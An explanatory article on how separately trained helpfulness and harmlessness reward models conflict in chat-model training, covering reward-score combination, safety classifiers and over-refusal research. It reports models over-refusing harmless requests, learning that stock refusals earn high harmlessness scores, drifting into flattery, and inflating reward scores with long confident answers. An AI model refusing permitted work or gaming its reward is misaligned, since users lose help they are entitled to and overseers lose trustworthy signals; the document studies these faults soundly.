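# Conflicts between separately trained safety and helpfulness objectives in AI models, and how to reconcile them

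## Background: who judges a model's answer, and when

AI chat models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude have to be useful without helping anyone do harm. Their developers usually measure helpfulness and safety separately. During training, scoring models rate answers for each quality. Developers then test the model before launch, and once the public is using it, safety filters check the traffic while the company tracks ratings and return visits. These measures can give conflicting results for the same answer, even when each works well by its own standard. As a result, users have harmless requests refused or receive unsafe answers or flattery.

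This can happen with an ordinary question such as "Which household cleaners must never be mixed?" Suppose the model could reply in one of three ways. The full answer lists the dangerous pairs and explains why they are dangerous. For example, bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner releases toxic chloramine vapour, and hydrogen peroxide with vinegar forms peracetic acid. In the refusal, the model declines to discuss dangerous combinations and refers the user to the manufacturer's safety sheet. The short, friendly reply mentions only bleach and ammonia and wishes the user happy cleaning. This example and all its numbers below are invented.

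### Reward models in training

Training starts from a language model that has learned to continue text from a large body of writing. Its developer first fine-tunes it on good sample answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing with more questions. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a reward model on their choices, and the language model writes new answers for the reward model to score (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The language model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to answers.

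A reward model is a model trained on human or AI judgments that gives an answer a score, which training then tries to raise. Usually it is a language model with a small extra layer, so that it reads the prompt and the answer and puts out a single number. Raters don't supply that number. They only choose the better answer of a pair, and the reward model learns scores that fit their choices. The standard loss for this, the Bradley–Terry loss, takes one line:

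$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the answer the rater chose, $y_r$ the one the rater rejected and $r$ the score. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. With a gap of 0, a rater is equally likely to prefer either answer. With a gap of 1, the chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer is 73%, and with a gap of 3 it is 95%. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score would leave it unchanged. A 1.2 from one reward model and a 0.2 from another are therefore not directly comparable.

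Invented scores for the cleaner question might look like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Thumbs-ups per 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2.0 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Short, friendly reply | 0.5 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Refusal | −1.0 | 1.2 | 1 |

The helpfulness model assigns a 95% chance that a rater prefers the full answer to the refusal. The harmlessness model assigns 27%, because a rater who looks only for harm has little reason to fault a refusal. *Context Over Content* (2026), a study of automated judges, includes a sample refusal to a prompt about household chemicals and states that a well-calibrated safety judge should always label such refusals safe. That is correct if the judge checks only whether the text contains anything harmful, but it leaves out the harm to a user who never gets the warning and mixes the two bottles.

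With a reward model in hand, the developer looks for the policy that earns the highest expected reward while staying close to its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The policy is $\pi$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of giving an answer and the frozen copy's, averaged over the answers the policy writes. This average is zero when the two behave identically, and large when the policy favours answers that the frozen copy would almost never give. $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the frozen copy.

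The penalty is there because a reward model only approximates what people want. Lambert writes that with too much training, the score usually keeps rising while real quality peaks and then declines. For instance, the policy may learn to write long, confident answers that are no more useful than before.

The protection the penalty gives depends on $\beta$. Suppose the starting model refuses the cleaner question 20% of the time and otherwise gives the full answer, and training uses only the harmlessness score. The best policy under the formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to add up to one. Refusals rise to 40% with $\beta = 1$ and to more than 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$. Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly, but it shifts the model in the same direction, and developers have used much smaller values of $\beta$. Bai, Jones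 and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set it to 0.001 and suspected that they might not need the penalty at all.

Commercial training uses more than two scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape the resulting model.

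### Tests before launch

The same OpenAI account, from May 2025, describes how a model goes from training to release. Engineers test many small training changes independently, combine them into one updated model and evaluate the result. Offline evaluations use fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talk to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block a launch. At that time the blocking evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and the company also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. A set of malicious requests would not contain the cleaner question, so evaluations based on such a set would not penalize a model for refusing it.

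The last step is an A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns users to the old or new model and compares the outcomes. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

Offline evaluations and A/B tests can rank the same two models differently, however large the samples. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) attributes this to users changing what they ask after seeing what a model can do. An offline evaluation gives both models the same prompts, but in an A/B test each model's answers influence the prompts it gets next.

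In Li's worked example, an old and a new model draft emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine emails, but for difficult emails the old model succeeds 30% of the time and the new one 70%. The new model also writes many more excellent routine drafts, so most of its users come back with something difficult, while most users of the old model stay with routine requests. Over two rounds, the old model's success rate is about 87% and the new model's is 81%. The old model therefore scores higher in the A/B test, even though the new one is at least as good on every kind of task.

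### Classifiers and metrics in use

Once the model is public, systems that had no part in its training judge its answers. One such system is a safety classifier, a separate model that labels requests or answers as allowed or not, usually while the system is in use. Anthropic compares it to the labeller behind an email spam filter. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic can run several classifiers at once, each trained to detect one kind of harm, and use them to steer an answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it.

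A classifier that detects discussion of chemical attacks may flag the full answer about cleaners because it mentions toxic vapour, even though the user wants to avoid making any. Safety-trained language models can make the same mistake without a classifier. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how they reject harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a Python process.

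Product metrics are collected after the answer reaches the user, and they measure approval or behaviour, such as the thumbs-up rate or return visits. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues at Meta (2026) treat A/B experiments as the standard for deciding whether a change improves engagement, with each readout taking seven days. To help choose which changes to test, they trained a classifier to predict whether a user will start a new session within six hours of the last one ending. They treat a return as associated with an answer, but don't claim that the answer caused it.

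That caution makes sense for the cleaner question. Someone who got the complete list may have no reason to come back that day. As in the table, the short, friendly reply may get more thumbs-ups from people who don't know what it left out.

### Errors, trade-offs and designs

A false positive is a harmless request, or in a bank an honest customer, that a check wrongly blocks. A false negative is a harmful request or a fraudulent customer that the check wrongly lets through. Many classifiers output a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the system blocks a request or customer. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

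Small error rates can also mislead when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It blocks 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so more than 90% of the blocked requests are harmless.

Over-refusal means refusing requests that the system could have answered safely. *OR-Bench* (2024), a test set for over-refusal, gives the example of a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. *AOR-Bench* (2026) applies the definition to models that take speech as input, where background sound may show that an alarming sentence is harmless. The cause of a given refusal is often hard to identify from outside. Lambert warns against blaming training alone, because the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and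 the filters around the model also contribute.

When objectives conflict, the options worth considering are those on the Pareto front, the set of options in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. On the helpfulness and harmlessness scores in the table, the full answer and the refusal are both on the front. The short reply isn't, because the full answer beats it on both scores. If thumbs-ups count as a third objective, the short reply joins the front because it gets the most. Adding a metric can therefore make a plainly inferior answer look defensible. The front also doesn't determine which option to pick, so someone still has to decide how much risk to accept for more help.

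A developer can build that decision into the system through a unified design, which weighs all objectives together, or a layered design, in which separate checks act one after another and each can block or redirect. A check has a veto if it can block an outcome regardless of the other scores. A unified system could weigh the small risk of the full cleaner answer against its considerable usefulness and allow it. In a layered system, the classifier may never see the helpfulness score and can block the answer because of the word "toxic".

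Real products mix the two. OpenAI's training weighs several reward signals together, and its finished models then run with further checks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about the safeguards for a model with strong hacking abilities, describes layers of trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of misuse. It also warns users that the extra checks sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security work.

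### Why companies divide the work

One reason to train the two objectives separately is the way the data is collected. Bai and colleagues, who reported early on that helpfulness and harmlessness often oppose each other, collected a separate set of comparisons for each. For helpfulness, workers asked the model for assistance and chose the better of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and chose the *more harmful* answer. It would be awkward to ask one person to do both in the same conversation.

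Some judgments also need expertise that few of the people who rate everyday answers for helpfulness have. Staff of the NNSA, the US agency responsible for nuclear security, spent a year probing Claude models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The company's policy and safeguards staff turned the list into a classifier.

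The deadlines for these judgments also differ. A classifier has to return a result while the user waits, whereas Meta's engagement readout takes a week. New forms of misuse also appear between model launches. Lambert notes that a model that has already had a lot of this training can be hard to change, for example to stop it from over-refusing. A company that needs a quick fix may find it easier to adjust a filter outside the model.

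The remaining reason is accountability. At Anthropic, a Safeguards organization handles deployment infrastructure, safety mechanisms and user policies, while other teams fine-tune the model. Anthropic says that when safeguards staff find harmful outputs, they can work with the fine-tuning teams on a new reward model or a different system prompt. This makes it fairly clear who should act when a dangerous answer gets through. Responsibility for refusing a question about bleach is harder to assign, since the reward model, the classifier or the system prompt could each have caused it.

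## Why helpfulness and harmlessness scores disagree

Some unnecessary refusals come from the data on which the harmlessness score is based. When Bai and colleagues trained an early Anthropic assistant, many versions gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed even slight displeasure. The researchers attributed this largely to how they had collected their harmlessness comparisons.

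### Examples of what not to do

Having workers pick the more harmful answer at every turn is a good way to find a model's weaknesses, but it steers each conversation towards worse answers. A reward model could learn from the data what to avoid, but the data contained almost no examples of a good answer to a harmful request, especially after the first turn. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", their nickname for a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it.

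Without such examples, "I can't answer that" gets a very good harmlessness score. The policy only has to recognise harmful requests to use this reply, which is easier than learning to give good answers on every subject. During training, its harmlessness scores rose to the top end of the range found in the data, while its helpfulness scores stayed in the ordinary range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness.

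The researchers partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. This gives helpfulness more influence but doesn't supply the missing examples. For later work, they planned to have workers choose the best answer instead of the worst. In an early trial, workers got confused when they had to provoke harm and then reward the least harmful answer, which showed that this approach needs careful instructions.

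An outside audit, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), suggests a further problem with the data. The auditors read about 4,200 of the conversations that counted as the more harmless of a pair. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained the harm. In 43.7% the answer was still harmful, but less so than the alternative. In the other 44.5% the model failed by writing nonsense, repeating the question or misunderstanding it. The auditors labelled each conversation only once, so the exact shares are uncertain, but a reward model trained on this data will often have given failed answers the higher score.

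The researchers also trained three older language models on the data. GPT-2 large, trained on the helpfulness half alone, refused 0.1% of a set of safe prompts. When trained on both the helpfulness and harmlessness halves, it refused 34% of the safe prompts and 61% of unsafe ones. On safe prompts about discrimination, it refused 92% of those that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people.

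Bai and colleagues measured the conflict by training reward models on different proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness data. A model trained on only one kind did far worse than chance on the other. Random guessing would get about half the comparisons right, so a score far below half means that the model tends to prefer the worse answer. Models trained on a mixture did well on both kinds, and larger models handled the mixture better. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% in their smallest model, with 13 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but by only 1.5% in the largest, with 52 billion.

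Objectives don't always conflict like this. Adding data on good summaries did not reduce either helpfulness or harmlessness. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) also found that separately trained reward models tended to rank pairs of dialogue answers in opposite orders, while their rankings of summaries matched about half the time, as they would if the two scores were unrelated.

### Fifty-four reward models

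Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for the conflict inside the reward models. They used the public version of the Anthropic comparisons and three sizes each of two small language model families, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. For every size, they trained helpful-only, harmless-only and mixed reward models with three random seeds each, for a total of 54 reward models.

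They tested them on 25 tasks from public benchmarks, 17 for helpfulness and 8 for harmlessness. In most tasks the reward model sees a better and a worse answer and has to give the better one the higher score. The mixed models often did worse than the model trained for the task at hand. To measure how much they had lost, the researchers defined behavioural retention:

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}$$

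$C_H$, $C_S$ and $C_{HS}$ are the sets of test items that the helpful-only, harmless-only and mixed models get right. Suppose that 80 out of 100 items are in $C_H$, $C_S$ or both, and the mixed model gets 48 of those 80 right. Retention is then $48/80 = 0.6$.

The average was 0.567 on the helpfulness tasks and 0.623 on the harmlessness tasks. Retention was high on ordinary tests, such as choosing the better answer to a general instruction (0.958 on AlpacaEval Hard) and preferring a refusal to an offensive answer (0.872). It was low on a test of whether answers stay on topic (0.249) and on the adversarial parts of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks good but doesn't do what the user asked. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy in per cent.

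| Test | Helpful-only | Harmless-only | Mixed | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Hard | 95.6 | 15.9 | 94.2 | 0.96 |
| LLMBar, adversarial "neighbor" set | 23.5 | 74.3 | 21.4 | 0.24 |
| Dangerous requests to refuse | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 | 0.43 |
| XSTest, prompts to refuse | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 | 0.86 |
| XSTest, prompts to answer | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 | 0.68 |

Some of these losses are serious. On dangerous requests, a harmless-only model almost always gave a refusal the higher score, while a mixed model did so less than half the time. But retention can also make joint training look worse than it is. XSTest combines harmful prompts with harmless ones that contain alarming words. The harmless-only models almost always scored a refusal higher, so they got nearly all the harmful prompts right and nearly all the harmless ones wrong. The helpful-only models had the opposite bias. Averaged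 over the two halves of the test, each kind of one-sided model scored about 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance, and the mixed models scored 75%. Only the mixed models had learned to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Retention doesn't reflect this improvement, because it counts everything that either one-sided model gets right.

Even when a mixed model ranked two answers correctly, its scores were closer to zero than a single-objective model's. In 2022, Bai and colleagues similarly found that reward models trained on mixed data were slightly under-confident. In reinforcement learning, a smaller gap between the scores of a good and a bad answer pushes the policy less strongly toward the good one.

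Harmless-only models did much better than helpful-only models on LLMBar, even though it tests helpfulness, and the same happened on the other adversarial sets. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to misleading answers.

The AlpacaEval row suggests a less flattering explanation, that the harmless-only models favour whichever answer looks less helpful. In AlpacaEval the better answer usually looks better too, and these models chose it only 16% of the time. They were also right only 44% of the time on the part of LLMBar without adversarial answers. Such a bias would help them pass an adversarial test, where the attractive answer is the wrong one. The audit makes the bias plausible, since so many of the preferred answers in the harmlessness data were failures. Adding harmlessness data to make a reward model harder to fool would therefore be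 risky.

### The neurons both objectives use

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the parts of the network responsible. A neuron is a single unit in the network, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. For each reward model, the researchers averaged every neuron's activation over the relevant training data and listed the most active tenth of the neurons.

The researchers tested whether these neurons matter by ablation, setting their activations to zero and repeating the tests. Without them, the harmless-only models lost 12 points on harmlessness tasks and gained slightly on helpfulness tasks. The helpful-only models lost 7 points on helpfulness tasks and gained about 5 on harmlessness tasks. The researchers conclude that the neurons support one objective and hinder the other.

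A simpler explanation for the gains is that ablation may merely have weakened the models' ranking of answers, whatever the ranking was. This would make their choices more random, which improves the score of a model that is nearly always wrong. On tests with two answers, almost every result moved towards 50%. The harmless-only models fell from 99% to 71% on the XSTest prompts that models should refuse and rose from 6% to 33% on the prompts they should answer.

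The results on shared neurons are harder to explain away. About half of all the neurons on either the helpful-only or the harmless-only list were on both, compared with 30% when the researchers drew neurons at random from the same layers. They then switched off different groups in the mixed models:

| Neurons switched off | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both lists | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
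| On the harmless-only list alone | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| On the helpful-only list alone | 0.0 | −0.8 |

With an overlap of that size, the shared group is about twice as large as either of the others, which may explain part of the difference. The shared neurons' importance to both objectives also doesn't prove a conflict, because they might carry information both need, such as whether an answer is about the question.

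The researchers used activation patching to decide between these possibilities. The three kinds of reward model start from the same pretrained network, so each neuron in one has a counterpart in the others. They copied the shared neurons' activations from a helpful-only model into the mixed model and recorded whether its accuracy on a task rose or fell, then did the same with a harmless-only model. They scored the task +1 if both patches changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect.

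If the shared neurons carried information useful to both objectives, the average should be positive. Across eight harmlessness tasks it was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. The same neurons therefore seem to carry different, incompatible information depending on the objective, and a mixed model has to compromise between the two. The evidence for this interference comes mainly from the harmlessness tasks, because the difference on helpfulness tasks (−0.04, against 0.09 for random neurons) is too small to conclude much from.

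The evidence also comes from small models. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the largest model in the study has 1.7 billion parameters, compared with 52 billion for Anthropic's largest model in 2022. On held-out comparisons similar to its training data, the smallest SmolLM2 model scored 64% when trained on both objectives, while the single-objective versions scored 70% and 71%. The largest scored 73% when trained on both, while its single-objective versions scored 75% and 74%. If the gap keeps shrinking as models grow, interference could be a minor problem in commercial reward models, but two families of small models are not enough to establish that.

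The other limitation is that the experiment used only one dataset. If its harmlessness labels often reward failed answers, the mixed model receives contradictory training signals, and its neurons may reflect bad labels as much as any conflict between helping and avoiding harm. Repeating the experiment with cleaner data would help separate these two causes.

### Three causes, three remedies

When a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score disagree, the two values may conflict, the data may not contain an answer that does better on both, or a single network may be failing to separate the two objectives. A developer who mistakes one cause for another may spend money on the wrong fix.

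Helpfulness and harmlessness scores sometimes disagree because the values themselves conflict. Suppose a user asks for a private person's home address. The user may want to send a wedding invitation or may be a stalker, and the model can't tell which. No answer both supplies the address and protects the person who lives there. More data won't remove this conflict, so someone has to decide which value comes first and write the decision down clearly enough for raters and models to apply it.

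Existing rules are often unclear. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values. It found that some principles contradict each other and others are too vague to separate good answers from mediocre ones. Models violated the written rules 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where they disagreed strongly with each other. Developers can therefore use disagreement between models to find the rules that most need rewriting.

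Some disagreement between the scores comes from gaps in the data. The cleaner question from the previous section may look like a value conflict if a rater sees only a refusal and a careless answer. Most of the conflict disappears if the rater also sees a full answer with clear warnings. Developers can fix this by collecting better answers and telling raters what a good one looks like.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested this in Anthropic's next project, *Constitutional AI*. They acknowledged that their workers had rewarded evasive answers. They kept the human labels for helpfulness but had a language model judge harmlessness by 16 written principles. The resulting assistant was almost never evasive and was less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. The researchers had also changed the test by telling the people who compared models to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both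 were equally harmless. Some of the improvement may come from that instruction, but this too supports the view that much of the earlier tension depended on what people had been asked to reward. With too much training, however, the new model added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

Another option is to clean existing data. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) searched the training part of the Anthropic dataset for comparisons that contradict similar ones, then had a language model check the most suspicious. It found 3,873 flawed records, including some in which raters had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal.

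A developer can test whether a disagreement comes from a data gap by looking for a third answer that beats both originals on both scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, using BeaverTails, a safety dataset in which the helpfulness and harmlessness labels favour different answers in 53.83% of pairs. They had language models write, criticise and revise new answers, then kept those that seemed better on every measure. On average, the new answers were much more harmless than the originals but slightly less helpful than the more helpful original. The remaining disagreement may be a real conflict, or the 7-billion-parameter models may not have been good enough to find the better answer.

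The evidence on deleting pairs whose labels disagree is mixed. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) found that training on all the pooled data gave much worse results as the share of conflicts rose, and that selecting the data prevented most of the decline. But in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), excluding every conflicting pair lowered average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset tested.

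The difference probably comes from how the two projects handled the labels. In a pooled dataset, "A is better" and "B is better" contradict each other. Vu and colleagues kept a separate label for each objective and combined the objectives only when updating the policy, so the policy can learn that A is more helpful and B is safer. Deleting the pair loses that information, often in the cases where the policy most needs guidance. On their safety dataset, 50–60% of the pairs their method chose as most informative were conflicting. However, reward models supplied both the labels and the main test scores, so the result still needs checking with human judges.

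Helpfulness and harmlessness scores can disagree because training a shared model on one objective disturbs what it has learned for the other. This can happen even when the values are compatible and the data is sound. Bai and colleagues found that larger models handled mixed data much better, which suggests using a larger model. Another remedy is to train the objectives separately and combine them afterwards. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) did this by learning one direction of change for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then adding both to the model. The two directions were partly aligned and the trade-off between the objectives was mild, which suggests that helpfulness and harmlessness don't always have to compete.

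Developers can also train separate reward models, as Meta did for Llama 2, so that neither score depends on neurons trained for the other. But the policy is still a single network that learns from both scores, and the resulting updates can push its weights in opposite directions.

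## Combining separate reward scores into one number

Reinforcement learning raises a single number, so a developer with two reward models has to combine their scores before training can use them. The usual method is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results:

$$R(x,y) = w_1\, r_1(x,y) + w_2\, r_2(x,y)$$

The weights used to combine reward scores often don't reflect the intended importance of each objective, because separately trained reward models have no common scale and a high score on one objective can offset a low score on another.

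### Two faults of the weighted sum

The invented scores for the cleaner question show that the result depends on the scale of each model's scores. With equal weights, the full answer gets 2.0 + 0.2 = 2.2 and the refusal gets −1.0 + 1.2 = 0.2, so training favours the full answer. Suppose the harmlessness scores were four times as large, perhaps because the raters agreed more often. The full answer would then get 2.0 + 0.8 = 2.8 and the refusal −1.0 + 4.8 = 3.8, so training would favour the refusal even with the same weights and the same harmlessness ranking.

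Even a reward model that fits its raters perfectly measures how much they agree, not how important the issue is. Raters might nearly all prefer a clearer layout but be divided over a subtle medical danger.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the other fault with an example in which answers are compared with a reference answer on each property. One answer beats its reference with probability 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Another does so with probability 0.45 on helpfulness and 0.99 on harmlessness. A Bradley–Terry reward model expresses a probability $p$ as a score gap of $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so the first answer gets 2.20 + 2.20 and the second −0.20 + 4.60. Both add up to about 4.4, so the weighted sum doesn't distinguish an answer that is good in both respects from one that is mediocre in one and excellent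 in the other. The sums still tie if the second answer's two probabilities are swapped, and the policy then gives up harmlessness instead of helpfulness.

### Llama 2's switch

Meta avoided adding the scores when it trained the chat version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023. Its helpfulness model and its safety model each produced a score between 0 and 1, written $R_h$ and $R_s$ here, and a rule chose which of them to use:

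$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The tag marked prompts that might lead to an unsafe answer. Meta then converted the chosen score back to the Bradley–Terry scale and standardized it to keep training stable and balance the score with the KL penalty. Finally, it subtracted that penalty from the score.

Under this rule, helpfulness can't offset a very low safety score. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. If the same rate holds for untagged prompts, almost half of the unsafe answers there would be scored on helpfulness alone.

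Tagged prompts have the opposite problem, because helpfulness doesn't count at all. If the cleaner question had a tag, the refusal would win because it scores higher on harmlessness.

The switch also brings back the problem of scale. On an untagged prompt, an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 and a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14. If the policy makes the answer slightly safer, raising its safety score to 0.16, the reward drops to 0.05. Standardizing can't fix this, because it happens after the switch has chosen between the two scores.

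### Adding logarithms of probabilities

Wang and colleagues kept the sum but transformed each score first. They derived the transformation from a goal: the trained policy should write the answers that the starting model would have written, given that they are good. By Bayes' rule, such a policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by the probability that the answer is good, with an exponent that controls the strength of the effect:

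$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

As explained in the background section, training on a reward $u$ with a KL penalty leads to the starting probability multiplied by $e^{u/\beta}$. The two expressions match if $u = \log p(\text{good} \mid x,y)$. If "good" means that a rater would prefer the answer to a reference answer, the Bradley–Terry model supplies the probability, and the reward becomes

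$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

With several objectives, the goal is an answer that is good on all of them. If the judgments are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum of the transformed scores:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

In the example, the first answer is good on both counts with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the second with probability 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.446. With $\beta = 1$ and equal starting probabilities, the trained policy gives the first answer about 1.8 times as often as the second, whereas under the raw sum it gives both equally often.

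The transformed sum acts as a logical AND because a product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor. If an answer has a 1% chance of being harmless enough, its combined probability is at most 1%, however helpful it is. The raw sum has no such limit. The AND is soft, though, because greater helpfulness can still make up for some loss of harmlessness. An answer with 0.45 on harmlessness and 0.85 on helpfulness (product 0.38) scores higher than one with 0.9 on harmlessness and 0.4 on helpfulness (product 0.36).

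The transformation also reduces the reward for improving an answer that is already good. Suppose one answer beats the reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. Training on raw scores with $\beta = 1$ increases the second answer's likelihood relative to the first by a factor of about ten, although few reward models could reliably tell the two apart. Training on transformed scores increases it by only about 1%.

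The independence assumption is that, for a given prompt and answer, a rater's judgments of helpfulness and harmfulness do not affect each other. Helpful answers can still be more harmful in general. The assumption is doubtful, because a rater who finds an answer dangerous may be reluctant to call it helpful.

Dependence between the judgments makes little difference for the two answers in the example. However the judgments are related, the probability of being good on both counts is between 0.8 and 0.9 for the first and between 0.44 and 0.45 for the second. Dependence matters more when the probabilities are middling. For example, one answer might have a probability of 0.6 on both properties, while a rival has 0.4 on one and 0.95 on the other. Under independence, the rival is slightly ahead, at 0.38 to 0.36. If the same raters tend to approve of the other answer on both counts, its joint probability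 could be as high as 0.6, while the rival's can't exceed 0.4. If the raters who find that answer helpful tend to be the ones who find it harmful, its joint probability could be as low as 0.2. Separate sets of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons can't show how the judgments are related, because nobody judged the same answer on both.

The method has no weights, but the choice of reference answers similarly affects the balance between objectives. If the reference for one objective is low, the model soon beats it, further improvement on that objective adds little reward, and training concentrates on the other. When Wang and colleagues trained for harmlessness alone, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. When they trained for both objectives, they used the starting model's median harmlessness score and the 75th percentile of its helpfulness scores.

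The researchers tested the method on the Anthropic comparisons, with small reward models and the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy. An answer counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. Training on the transformed sum produced more wins than training on the best of nine weighted sums, at the same distance from the starting model. The transformed sum also did better when the researchers skipped training and picked the highest-scoring of up to 191 sampled answers. Such selection leaves little room for exploiting errors in the reward model, so the gain there probably comes from the sum acting as a logical AND.

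Both parts of the transformation were necessary. Subtracting the reference without the logarithm changed nothing, and using the logarithm with a fixed reference of zero made results worse. However, the evaluator was trained on the same Anthropic comparisons as the reward models. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the preferred answer in those comparisons is often a failed one, a fault the evaluator would therefore miss.

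### A heavier penalty for low scores

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took their transformation from economics. The Inada conditions describe a person for whom the first piece of bread is worth a great deal and each further piece less. Applied to rewards, the idea is that improving a dangerous answer should count for more than improving one that is already safe. With the settings that worked best, the harmlessness score $r$ became

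$$u(r) = \begin{cases} \ln(1+r) & \text{if } r > 0 \\ 2r & \text{if } r \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The researchers doubled harmlessness scores below zero, shrank those above zero, and added the result to the unchanged helpfulness score. This sum doesn't work as a logical AND, which would require a response to be both harmless and helpful, because the helpfulness score has no upper limit. For example, a harmlessness score of −3 becomes −6, but a helpfulness score of 7 still outweighs it.

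The researchers trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and had a larger language model compare its answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum of the reward scores. On harmlessness, 55% of comparisons were ties, and the new model won 75% of the rest. On helpfulness, it won 52% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The model trained on the plain sum had some strange habits, such as answering a question about hot dog toppings with compliments, a smiley and a notice that it was not a doctor.

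Most of the benefit came from the doubled penalty. With that penalty alone, the model won 65% on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness, about as good on average as with both changes. With the logarithm alone, its helpfulness win rate fell to 7% because it evaded questions. It isn't obvious why a lighter penalty for harm would cause more evasion, so the method may be sensitive to its settings or to chance in training. The fixed threshold is also a weakness, because Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine where zero lies for a given prompt. Wang and colleagues gave this as one reason their own fixed reference failed.

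### What fixed weights cannot reach

Even with perfect scores on a common scale, a weighted sum can't select every reasonable compromise. Suppose a policy can give one of three answers, with helpfulness and safety scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). All three are on the Pareto front, since none beats another on both scores. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and safety $1-w$, the weighted sums are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4. One of the first two is always at least 0.5, so the third answer never has the highest sum.

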